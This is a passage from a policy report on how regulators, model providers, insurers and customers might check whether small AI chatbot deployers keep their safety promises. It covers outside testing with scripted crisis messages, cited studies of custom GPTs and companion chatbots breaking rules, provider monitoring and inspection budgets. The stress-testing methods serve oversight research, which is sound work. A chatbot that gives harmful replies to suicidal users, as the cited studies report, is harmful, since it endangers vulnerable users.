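The agency had a written procedure for such reviews, called the Enforcement Workbook, but did not use it. DLA Piper reports that the agency also did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

The choice of companies was a more basic limitation. All 32 came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore left out every employer that had decided the law did not apply to it or had ignored the law.

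For those employers, the agency relied mainly on complaints and received extremely few. A job seeker can't easily complain about a tool that nobody has disclosed. Complaining was difficult even for people who knew what to say. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

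The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. That reply is weak, since an agency that hardly looks for violations should expect to find few. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Its promises included handling complaints better, consulting the technology office, monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year, and using interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

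But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some, according to Timko and Schmidt. The promised changes should therefore do more to improve its reviews of employers that publish audits than to help it find employers that don't.

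Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but the extra staff can't determine whether an employer's tool falls under the law unless they can find out how the employer uses it.

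### Payment, instructions and scope

Three things can go wrong in these systems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The strongest evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer hired them. The allegations against Delve, the compliance start-up, also concern auditors with a commercial reason to approve whatever they received. In New York the employer still hires the auditor, although the auditor is not allowed to have a financial stake in the result.

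Regulators often try to solve this problem by authorising auditors, but every auditor in the Gujarat study had a certificate. The checks behind a certificate can also be weak. The US Defense Department's inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising the private assessors in its contractor cybersecurity scheme. A firm could therefore gain the power to certify others before anyone had confirmed that it met all the requirements itself. The finding doesn't show that any assessor did bad work. A government that certifies AI auditors would need to check their qualifications and also repeat some of their tests, as the Gujarat engineers did.

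Even honest auditors can miss paper-only programmes if they are required to check too little. In New York, an auditor can calculate impact ratios from pooled data, leave out applicants whose race is unknown, and still meet the city's rules. Assigning auditors at random and paying them better would not change what they have to calculate. The federal health-privacy audits had a similar weakness, since they covered only a few of the requirements. At the chatbot firm, an honest auditor told to confirm that the firm has a self-harm policy would do so without checking whether the firm follows it.

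If firms can decide that a rule does not apply to them, they may never be audited. Better pay and instructions for auditors in New York would improve the few audits that employers publish, but would not affect the other employers. The Gujarat package had the same limit, since it did not persuade more plants to submit audits.

For small AI deployers, scope may be the most important of the three. Many have never had an outside audit of their AI, so they have had no auditor to bribe or misdirect. Some will not know that a rule covers them, and the law may treat two firms with the same product differently based on how each describes the product's use.

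New York could reduce the uncertainty at little expense by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it claims to be exempt, why. Employers would still be assessing themselves, and some would answer falsely. But while an employer that posts nothing on its website gives investigators no claim to check, they could compare a written answer with the vendor's customer list or with how the firm's recruiters work.

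## What can be tested from outside the firm?

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, write what a customer in trouble might write, and see how it replies. In an *outside test*, the tester has only a user's access and no help from the firm, so the firm can't pick which conversations the tester sees. Researchers have tested hundreds of small chatbots this way and found that many broke published rules. But users can't see most of the work behind the self-harm promise.

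### Turning a promise into a test

Suppose the 12-person firm's policy also includes the sentence "The chatbot gives anyone who mentions suicide the number of a crisis line." The tester first decides what a user would see if this were true. After a message about suicide, the reply should contain a working number for a line that serves the user's country. The tester then writes several conversations in which a customer mentions suicide, some plainly and some indirectly ("You can stop the reminders, I won't be around in March").

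The tester also has to decide how many messages to send before judging a chatbot. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* found that many therapy chatbots gave a hotline number, but often only after the user asked how to reach a person. A tester who stopped after one message would have given those chatbots a failing mark. Stopping early can also make a chatbot seem safer than it is. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten language models as companions and found that safety risks grew as conversations went on.

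Next, the tester repeats each conversation, because a language model can answer the same message differently. If the chatbot leaves out the number in one conversation in ten, a tester who runs the conversation ten times has about a 35% chance of missing the fault (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Scoring is easy here because the number is either in the reply or not. Testing a promise to "respond with care" would require a detailed scoring guide and more than one scorer.

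An outside test can check only part of what the firm has promised:

| Part of the promise | What the user sees | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a crisis number | The number | Yes |
| The filter flags the message | Usually nothing | No |
| An alert reaches the reviewer | Nothing | No |
| A person reads the conversation within an hour | Nothing, unless that person makes contact | Only if they make contact |
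| That person is trained | Nothing | No |

A mental health chatbot called Sona has a human review much like the one the firm promises. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports that when a user's questionnaire answers suggested suicidal thoughts, the user immediately saw a message with crisis numbers and clinicians got an alert on their messaging system. In the first phase of the study, a clinician began trying to reach the user after 11 minutes on average and always within 54.

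An outside tester could have seen the crisis message and the clinician's call, but not the alert or the log of contact attempts. Sona's clinicians tried to contact everyone who triggered an alert. But at a firm whose reviewers contact only the people they are worried about, a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether a reviewer judged the tester's message harmless or the firm has no reviewer.

The tester should at least keep the account open long enough for someone to respond. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script to test five companion apps, then returned after 4 and 25 hours to record any notifications. In the European Union, testers could also request the personal data a firm holds on them, which might include a reviewer's notes, although a dishonest firm could write those notes after receiving the request.

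Testing a human control that works can do harm. After one Sona participant described a concrete suicide plan, the clinician requested a welfare check and police visited. A convincing test message could send police to somebody's home or occupy a clinician whom another user needs. An auditor working with the firm can warn a manager beforehand, but an outside tester can't without giving the test away. The outside tester should at least be ready to tell anyone who gets in touch that it was a test.

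### Testing 782 custom GPTs

The largest test of small deployers concerned *custom GPTs*, chatbots that people build on OpenAI's models by writing instructions and optionally adding files or links to other services. Builders can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) checked whether custom GPTs followed three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid romantic companions, academic dishonesty and compromising other people's privacy. OpenAI set these rules, so the study did not test promises that the builders had written themselves.

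The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking" and completed tests on 782 GPTs. A language model, GPT-4o, read each GPT's description and wrote five direct requests that might lead it to break the relevant rule. Software typed these into the ordinary chat page. GPT-4o then judged the replies against a more detailed version of the rule, which the researchers had written because OpenAI's wording was brief. A GPT failed if any of its replies was judged to break the rule.

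By this standard, 58.7% of the GPTs failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall figure is not an estimate for the whole store because it depends heavily on the search terms. For example, a GPT found by searching for "girlfriend" will probably play that role.

A person independently scored 40 replies to check the automated judge and agreed with it on 39 (97.5%). Agreement was high, but the sample was small, so the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. False alarms also add up, because one reply marked bad is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly marked 2.5% of good replies as bad, about 12% of GPTs that gave five good replies would fail (1 − 0.975⁵). False alarms were probably rarer than that, at least for the cybersecurity GPTs, because only 7.4% of them failed for any reason.

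The researchers had also tried indirect requests that used stories or role-play. Three people scored a sample of the replies and agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance, so the researchers left these requests out of the main test. A firm's promise can be just as hard to test if reasonable people disagree about what would break it.

### Whose safeguard did the tester see?

If the chatbot firm's product gives a crisis number, the credit may belong to the model provider. Rodriguez and colleagues looked into this by sending the same requests to GPT-4 without any customisation. They could compare 688 of the GPTs:

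| | GPT-4 also passed | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

Of the 382 GPTs that failed, 348 (91%) did so on requests that GPT-4 failed too. The researchers concluded that most violations came from the underlying model. GPT-4 also passed in 292 (95%) of the 306 cases where a GPT passed, so a pass was very little evidence that the builder had added a safeguard.

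The chatbot firm's sentence about the crisis number could therefore be true even if nobody at the firm did anything to make it so, and it might stop being true when the provider updates the model. To find out what the firm has added, a tester who knows which underlying model it uses could run the same conversations on that model. They could also look for something the model can't do alone, such as bringing a member of staff into the chat.

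Failures are ambiguous too, because a filter that misses a message looks the same from outside as no filter. A firm whose chatbot misses only indirect hints may just have a weak filter, but if the chatbot repeatedly ignores "I want to kill myself", it's hard to believe that any filter is working.

### Privacy policies and data flows

Privacy policies are well suited to outside testing because they describe how a firm handles data, and some of that handling leaves evidence that outsiders can check.

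*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,592 Actions, the connections through which custom GPTs send data to outside services. OpenAI requires every Action to have a privacy policy. Wu, Jaff and colleagues used a language model to list the data each Action requested and check its policy for each item. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy consistent with all the data they collected, though almost half had one consistent with more than half of that data.

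The 5.8% figure for consistent Actions is probably too low. Two people checked a sample and found that about one in seven of the inconsistencies the software reported were wrong. Together, the published error rates imply that the software wrongly flagged nearly half of the items the policies did cover, and one such mistake was enough to remove an Action from the consistent group. The researchers also worked from each Action's written specification and did not observe what it sent, so they were mostly comparing two documents.

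Some of the policies had faults that a reader could find without software. Many Actions shared the same policy text, and among those whose text appeared at least four times, 27% had an empty policy and 5.3% had OpenAI's own. Another 3.8% had a tracking pixel, an invisible image that websites use to follow visitors. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the policy links for 109 outside services, and 92 opened. One link was still a placeholder from an example.

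In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded everything their browser sent. Three of the chatbots, ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. All three privacy policies named some of the companies that received data but left out Clarity.

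This is unusually good evidence of a gap between policy and practice, because the researchers observed the practice directly. A clean result would have been much weaker evidence of compliance, since a browser test covers only what leaves the user's computer, and a firm can pass data on from its own servers afterwards. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, sent its Clarity data through Copilot's own web address. The study also tested popular chatbots, so we can infer little from it about how often small deployers do the same.

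### Companion chatbots and their self-harm policies

Few studies have compared a chatbot's self-harm policy with its behaviour. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, came close. They read the published policies of 25 consumer chatbots, then held three conversations with each, posing as a different teenager each time: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who used drugs or alcohol. Two paediatricians scored the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

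All ten general-purpose assistants had a policy on self-harm content, and they referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 22 of 30 conversations. Seven of the 15 companion chatbots had such a policy, but all 15 together made a referral in only 5 of 45 conversations.

The published results don't separate out the companion chatbots with a policy, but they do set an upper limit. Those seven chatbots had 21 conversations in total, so even if they made all five referrals, they made one in only 24% of their conversations. This doesn't prove that they broke a promise, since a policy on self-harm content may only ban certain material. Two of the three teenagers also had a different problem, and each conversation took place only once.

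Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that repeating tests matters a good deal. Their study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research organisation FAR.AI. A language model played six suicidal characters, each at two stages of crisis, in 960 conversations with six products. The researchers ran every combination ten times, and another model scored the replies.

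The safest product, Claude Sonnet 5, gave at least one reply that the scoring model classed as harmful in 46.7% of its conversations. A tester who held only one conversation would have had an almost even chance of seeing such a reply. The differences between types of product were much larger. Companion apps referred users to crisis help in 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Six experts reviewed the definitions behind these scores but not the scores themselves, so the scoring model's error rate is less certain than in the GPT study.

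Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the failures came from a model's training, the deployer's instructions or the product's design. They also had no specific promises to test. According to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), companion platforms rarely disclose their safety policies, and the policies they do disclose often don't predict how the chatbot behaves. When a firm discloses no policy, an outside tester can still show that its product is dangerous, but can't show that its policy is false.

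### Enough to disprove a claim, rarely enough to confirm one

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's answers. Auditors with access to a model's inner workings can attack it more effectively and investigate why it fails. The information an outsider lacks at the chatbot firm is more ordinary and includes the rota, the alerts and the log.

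*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats outside access as the minimum for an informative audit and accepts that some audits will need more. Outside access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, and testers can easily repeat their questions.

How much access a tester needs depends on the claim. If a firm says its chatbot gives anyone who mentions suicide the number of a crisis line, an outsider can disprove this with a single conversation in which the chatbot fails to do so. A thousand conversations in which it gives the number would make the claim more believable but wouldn't prove it. An outsider usually can't confirm or disprove a claim that a trained person reviews every flagged conversation. Outside tests are therefore most useful against false public claims about what a product does, such as Workado's claim that its detector was 98% accurate.

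Building a copy of the product doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) reconstructed organisations' chatbots to test whether the chatbots' answers followed the organisations' policies. The copies left out many of the tools, workflows and internal rules behind the real products, and the chatbot firm's human review would be among those missing parts. The copies' estimated error rates also varied with which model judged the answers.

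Test results also go out of date. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, reports that chatbots now respond much better than earlier versions to explicit statements about suicide. Companies may update a product without announcing it, so a tester should save the full conversation with its date and repeat the test before accusing a firm of a current failure.

Testers may also break a product's terms of service. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their automated testing broke OpenAI's terms, and they left the automation software out of their public release. They stayed within OpenAI's limit of 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, sending five requests to each of 782 GPTs would take one account almost ten days. Testing by hand, as Brewster and colleagues did, avoids breaking a ban on automation, but the terms may also forbid accounts under a false name.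 A firm with a paper-only policy has an obvious motive to write strict terms.

### What can the model provider see?

A deployer that uses a model over the internet sends each user's message to the provider's servers. The provider can therefore record the messages, the replies and the instructions the deployer wrote for its chatbot. If the provider also supplies the safety filter, it can compare its own count of flagged messages with the deployer's log. It can't see whether anybody at the deployer read an alert.

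OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company monitored use of its models at the time. Automated classifiers looked for content that might break its rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers worked. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. It also investigated unusual traffic from software that used its models.

This monitoring was meant to catch people misusing the model. A chatbot firm that never appointed a reviewer would not trigger it, because the firm's messages would look like ordinary customer support. OpenAI may have changed its methods since 2023, but monitoring messages cannot show whether another company has someone on duty.

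OpenAI set more specific requirements for custom GPTs. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, every GPT had to pass automated and manual checks before publication. OpenAI also banned Actions from collecting passwords and similar credentials, though it warned in its policies that it might not review Actions. Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions used at least one that collected credentials. They read specifications downloaded from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have run the same check.

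OpenAI's response to complaints was also limited. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed it their evidence, it expressed interest five days later and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. Two weeks after that, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. OpenAI may have disagreed with some of the findings, since the researchers had expanded its rules, but GPTs that openly offered romance were still easy to find in a store that banned them, so the review was not working well for that rule.

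A provider could ask for more from deployers whose products carry higher risks. For any chatbot that people might write to in a crisis, it could require a human reviewer, then ask for the rota and a sample of response times when it reviews the account. Accepting a written assurance instead would amount to sending small firms another questionnaire. The provider could also send test messages through the deployer's product and ask when somebody opened the alert. Because the provider would know when it sent each message, a firm with no reviewer would have to invent an answer.

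Privacy is one objection to giving providers this role. People who write about suicide to a billing chatbot may not know that another company receives their words, and closer monitoring could mean that more strangers read them. The number and timing of flagged messages would reveal much less than their text.

Providers also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because they lose income when they suspend a deployer, much as Gujarat's auditors risked losing a client by reporting pollution. A provider that sells its own chatbot may instead have a motive to be too strict with deployers that compete with it. Outsiders can't judge whether a provider treats its deployers fairly unless it publishes how many deployers it reviewed, what it found and what it did.

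Providers cannot monitor every deployer. A firm can download an *open-weight* model, a trained model released for others to run, and use it on its own computers without sending the maker anything. Other firms buy access through an intermediary. Jazlan and colleagues describe services such as OpenRouter that pass messages on to many different models, so the provider may not be able to tell which deployer a message came from. Strict monitoring could push careless firms towards either option. An outside test would still work on these firms' products, because the tester needs only a user's account.

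## How could oversight check small deployers at a cost they can bear?

An inspector who spends two or three days with a firm's logs, staff and software will learn far more than one who only reads its policy, but such visits are expensive and there are many firms. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that about 222,750 EU businesses with at least ten employees use AI. It also estimates that member states would need at least 117 full-time staff between them to supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, or 55 if the Commission's AI Office did the work centrally. The ratio of businesses to staff overstates the problem, because most of those businesses will never run a high-risk system and other officials will supervise other kinds of AI, but regulators still won't visit every firm.

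California's budget is even smaller. The state's new privacy rules on security audits, risk assessments and automated decisions affect 52,326 businesses, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. The agency expected to spend an extra $129,035 a year, or about $2.50 per business, on answering complaints and handling the required filings.

### What a check costs the firm

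The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that a small business covered by the rules will pay $6,058 to $38,225 initially and $16,377 a year in ongoing costs. These estimates cover all three sets of rules, so the AI-related cost is lower.

Cost estimates for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate come from companies that sell help getting one. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $15,000 to $60,000 for most small and mid-sized organisations, including preparation. The certifier's fees are typically between $5,000 and $25,000. ISMS.online gives a British range of £8,000 to more than £50,000.

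*Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* (Młodawski and Wolniak) cites much higher first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000 for a 50-person start-up with one AI system. Figures this large warrant caution. CEPS (2021), a think tank whose cost study fed into the debate on the EU AI Act, had to correct a similar claim. Its estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 was for setting up an entirely new quality management system, which only providers of high-risk systems need. By contrast, the European Commission puts the cost of documentation and user information for one high-risk system at about €8,000.

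Suppose the 12-person chatbot firm can buy a shared on-call service for its self-harm alerts for $20,000 a year. At CertPro's prices, a certificate would cost between $15,000 and $60,000. If the founder can afford only one and customers ask for the certificate, the founder may well choose the certificate. An expensive check can therefore lead to the paper-only policy it was meant to catch. The Pentagon paused its certification scheme for contractors partly because of costs like these.

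### Three ways to spend 2,000 hours

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 small deployers, 400 of which have paper-only programmes, and has 2,000 inspector hours a year, roughly one full-time job. A live test takes 20 hours and identifies 80% of the paper-only firms tested. These numbers and the other inputs in the table are invented.

| Plan | Hours | Paper-only firms found |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review of every firm, two hours each, catching 6% | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 400 × 0.06 = 24 |
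| Live tests of 100 firms chosen at random | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 40 × 0.8 = 32 |
| Outside test of every firm, half an hour each, then live tests of 50 flagged firms (70% of them paper-only) and 25 random ones | 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 | 28 + 8 = about 36 |

The combined plan does best, but only by a small margin, and the ranking depends on guesses. Desk review would match it by catching 9% of the 400 paper-only firms, or 36, instead of 6%. Nobody has measured the share that desk review catches among AI deployers, and it could easily be above or below 9%.

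The combined plan also depends on how well the outside tests identify paper-only firms. If the flagged firms were no more likely than others to be paper-only, the plan would find about 24 paper-only firms and the regulator would have wasted 500 hours. The plan beats random live tests only if at least about 60% of the flagged firms are paper-only, which may be hard to achieve because outside tests usually can't show whether anyone reads the alerts.

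Inspectors also need the skill to recognize problems. New York's agency missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors found in the same hiring audits, so the 80% is a demanding assumption.

The plans also take different amounts of firms' time. If each firm spent ten hours assembling documents for a desk review, the 1,000 firms would together spend 10,000 hours, five times as many as the inspectors. Under the combined plan, 925 of the firms would spend no time.

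### What the random visits add

If the regulator could find another 25 firms as suspicious as the first 50, visiting them instead of 25 random firms would catch about six more paper-only firms. The random visits are still worth making.

Visits can catch firms that outside tests can't, such as one whose chatbot gives the right responses but whose alerts go to an unread mailbox. They also let the regulator check whether the flags work, by comparing the failure rate among flagged firms with the rate among the rest. Finally, the regulator can use the results to estimate how common paper-only programmes are. With 25 visits the estimate would be poor, since eight failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 65%. After four years and 100 visits, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%, which would still be more than anyone knows about AI deployers now.

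A regulator of small AI deployers starts with almost no data on risk, and if it visits only firms that attract complaints, it will learn only about those firms. Random visits would let it learn about others too. *Risk-based regulation for all* (2022), a paper on methods of choosing whom to inspect, reports a consensus that random inspection is a poor option, as is trying to inspect everybody. That consensus makes sense for a regulator that already has good data on risk.

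The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, mixes the two. According to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA’s Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* (2025), its list of workplaces to inspect includes a random sample of those that failed to report their injury data. It also includes some that reported low injury rates, typically to check that the data are accurate. An AI regulator could similarly visit a few firms that claim to be exempt and a few that passed every outside test.

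### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best-known evidence on random inspection comes from California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not inspected. All were in high-injury industries. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or business survival.

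The agency chose its inspections at random, but the study was not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to carry out a visit. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as "moderate", although the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

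A later study examined federal inspections of workplaces that OSHA had listed as especially dangerous. For many of them, OSHA chose at random which to visit in a given year. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, describes results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at inspected workplaces over the year of the visit and the next three. The evidence is suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

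The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger drop in serious injuries, 9% over five years, or 2.4 per inspection. Part of the difference is probably that the 4% estimate isn't adjusted for inspections in the comparison group. Within three years of the lottery, inspectors had visited 24% of the workplaces that lost it. The visits look cheap on either estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

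Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have visited. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. In a 2024 article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they explain that a workplace with a bad record isn't necessarily dangerous today, and that the worst workplaces don't always improve after a visit. They also acknowledge concerns about the fairness and transparency of letting software choose.

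This kind of targeting needs data that AI regulators don't have. OSHA had injury logs from thousands of workplaces and ten years of inspections. An AI regulator could start collecting such data by choosing at random which flagged firms to inspect. If it flags 100 firms and can visit only 50, it should draw lots, then compare the two groups a year later. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparisons without a random draw can be very inaccurate.

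The Californian study included firms with as few as ten employees, so it is closer to the chatbot firm's situation than most research on safety programmes. But employers pay for their workers' injuries through insurance, and Levine told Congress that such inspections therefore save them billions of dollars a year (Levine 2012), though that is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces. A chatbot firm usually pays nothing when its filter misses a suicidal customer, unless somebody finds out and sues, so it has less reason to welcome an inspector's advice.

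### When skipping the control pays

Most firms will not be inspected in a given year. Johnson and colleagues say that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. The fear of inspection therefore has to influence the rest, but a simple calculation suggests that it often won't.

Suppose a control costs $20,000 a year, the chance of an inspection is 2%, and an inspector always notices if the control is missing. A founder who skips the control saves $20,000 for certain and risks a penalty of *F* dollars. On average, skipping pays if:

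0.02 × *F* < 20,000, or *F* < 1,000,000

The penalty therefore has to exceed $1 million. If the inspector notices only 80% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $1.25 million. Under the combined plan above, a paper-only firm has about a 9% chance of being found out, so the penalty has to exceed about $220,000.

Few small firms face penalties like that. Under the EU AI Act, a firm with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000, so it can expect to save money by skipping a €20,000 control unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. Colorado's 60-day cure period can reduce the penalty to nothing.

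Real firms don't follow this calculation exactly. Many founders would want someone to help a suicidal customer whatever the law said. Others could lose more than the fine, for example if their largest client leaves or an injured user sues. People are also bad at judging small risks, and a founder whose competitor has just had a visit may think the chance is far above 2%.

Penalties can also deter less than this calculation suggests. A firm with $50,000 in the bank can't pay $1 million, so raising the penalty above what it owns does little to deter it. The calculation also assumes that the firm decided whether to comply. If the trained colleague left and alerts started going to an unread mailbox, no one made a decision based on the $20,000. A larger penalty won't help there, but sending a test message might, because the lack of a reply would reveal the problem.

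For these reasons, a regulator would probably do better to raise the chance of detection than to raise the maximum fine. One cheap way is to reinspect every firm it catches, because a founder who knows an inspector will return in six months no longer faces only a 2% chance of inspection.

### A minimum evidence file

Inspectors could work faster if small firms kept the right records, which can be short. Four items would be enough, at first, to check the chatbot firm's promise to review flagged conversations within an hour.

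| Item | What the firm keeps | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | The name of the person responsible, a deputy for holidays, and what each may do, such as take over a chat | Call that person and ask for a demonstration |
| Automatic logs | The time of each flag, the time a reviewer opened it, and a one-line decision | Compare the number of flags with the model provider's count |
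| Dated test results | A test message every month, some at night, with the wording and response time | Send another one |
| One failure and its repair | What went wrong, who noticed, what changed, and a later test that passed | Look for the gap in the logs and the change in the software |

The record of a failure is the most useful item and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the model provider changed the format of its safety flags in March, the alerts stopped, and the monthly test exposed the problem nine days later. An account of this would show that somebody uses the tests and would include dates and software changes that an inspector can check. But a firm with 40 flags in six months may have had no late reviews, and a rule that demands a failure would push it to invent one. The regulator should accept a record of a failed test instead, or of a drill in which the founder switches off the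 alert to see who notices. It also has to avoid punishing firms for the failures they record, or they will stop recording them.

The file should take a few hours to set up and perhaps an hour a month to maintain. It would also help a founder who reads every alert on a phone but currently has no record of this to show anyone.

Młodawski and Wolniak propose a more elaborate version for software firms. After interviewing five Polish start-ups with 10 to 60 staff, they designed a system that stores safety documents beside the program code. Each legal requirement is assigned to a named person, the software records every edit, and the firm can't release a new version of the product while a required document is missing. A language model may draft the text, but a person has to approve it.

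This should make records easier to keep, because developers already work that way. However, Młodawski and Wolniak have shown it only on an imaginary company, have not yet measured its costs, and admit that staff may treat the checklists as a formality. The gate also opens when the text is complete, so the chatbot firm could write its sentence about the one-hour review, approve it and release the product with nobody on call. A better gate would stay shut unless a reviewer had answered a test message in the past week.

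### Singapore's testing scheme and Britain's questionnaire

Singapore has tried to build a market for outside testing. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the country's media and technology regulator, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the foundation's report, describes how the testers examined finished applications and rarely used standard test sets, because a summary tool in a hospital and a customer service chatbot fail in different ways. The report recommends checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. At the chatbot firm, checking those steps could show whether the filter fired and the alert went out.

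The pilot's rules limited it to technical testing and excluded "process compliance", according to the AI Verify Foundation. A tester could therefore measure how many suicidal messages the filter missed without asking who was on duty. This is a serious gap because 12 of the 17 applications had a person in the loop, and their safety depends partly on what that person does.

The testing also took more than 100 participants "hundreds of hours", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, and needed human experts at every stage. The organisations had volunteered for it, and firms with something to hide won't apply to a scheme like this, though it can help willing firms find their faults.

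The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as ongoing. Singapore also drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines covering four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). Small firms may get more from the kit than from the pairing, since they can use the kit without hiring anyone.

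In November 2024 the British government consulted on a cheaper approach, AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire intended mainly for small firms and start-ups. It covers an organisation's processes for managing AI and does not test the product. A founder who has never thought about who handles complaints could learn a lot by completing it. But the answers give outsiders about as much evidence as the defence contractors' self-scores. The questionnaire would be more useful to an overseer if firms had to attach a record, such as last month's log, to every "yes".

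### Sharing an auditor

Small firms could also share the cost of inspectors. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the 2,000 hours above would cost $200,000, or $200 for each of the 1,000 firms. That is far below the price of a certificate because inspectors would not visit most of the firms.

The drawback of the low price is that, in any year, 925 of the firms would have no test result to show a customer, so some would still need to buy a certificate. The pool helps the public, which wants fewer paper-only firms, more than it helps an individual firm that wants to prove it is honest.

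Sharing also spreads the work of designing tests. If it takes 200 hours to write and check a good set of test messages imitating people in crisis, one firm could never spare the time, but 50 similar chatbot firms sharing the work would need only four hours each. The auditors should keep some of the messages secret and replace them regularly, or firms will tune their filters to the test. Whoever runs the pool should assign the auditors and repeat some of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

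### Insurers and large customers

Both regulators and insurers might check small deployers. An insurer that pays when a chatbot harms someone has a financial reason to care whether the reviewer exists. It could offer a lower premium to firms that let it send test messages.

An insurer may also find that inspecting a small deployer costs more than the policy earns. At $100 an hour, a 20-hour live test would use up a $2,000 premium. The insurer can instead send a questionnaire, exclude the risk, or later refuse a claim because the answers were false, but none of these puts a reviewer on duty. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites work by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on the history of cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance have limits as ways of regulating AI safety.

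Large customers are better placed to check small deployers. A phone company that uses the chatbot firm's product can send test messages through its own account, and its contract could require the firm to share the log of flagged conversations each month. It can also leave, which a small supplier will fear more than a 2% chance of a fine. But the purchasing department may mainly want a document that protects the company if something goes wrong, and a questionnaire provides that. Answering different questionnaires from 20 customers can also take more of a founder's time than the safety work does. The customers would do better to agree on one evidence file and take turns sending the test messages.

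### Cheaper compliance and cheaper paperwork

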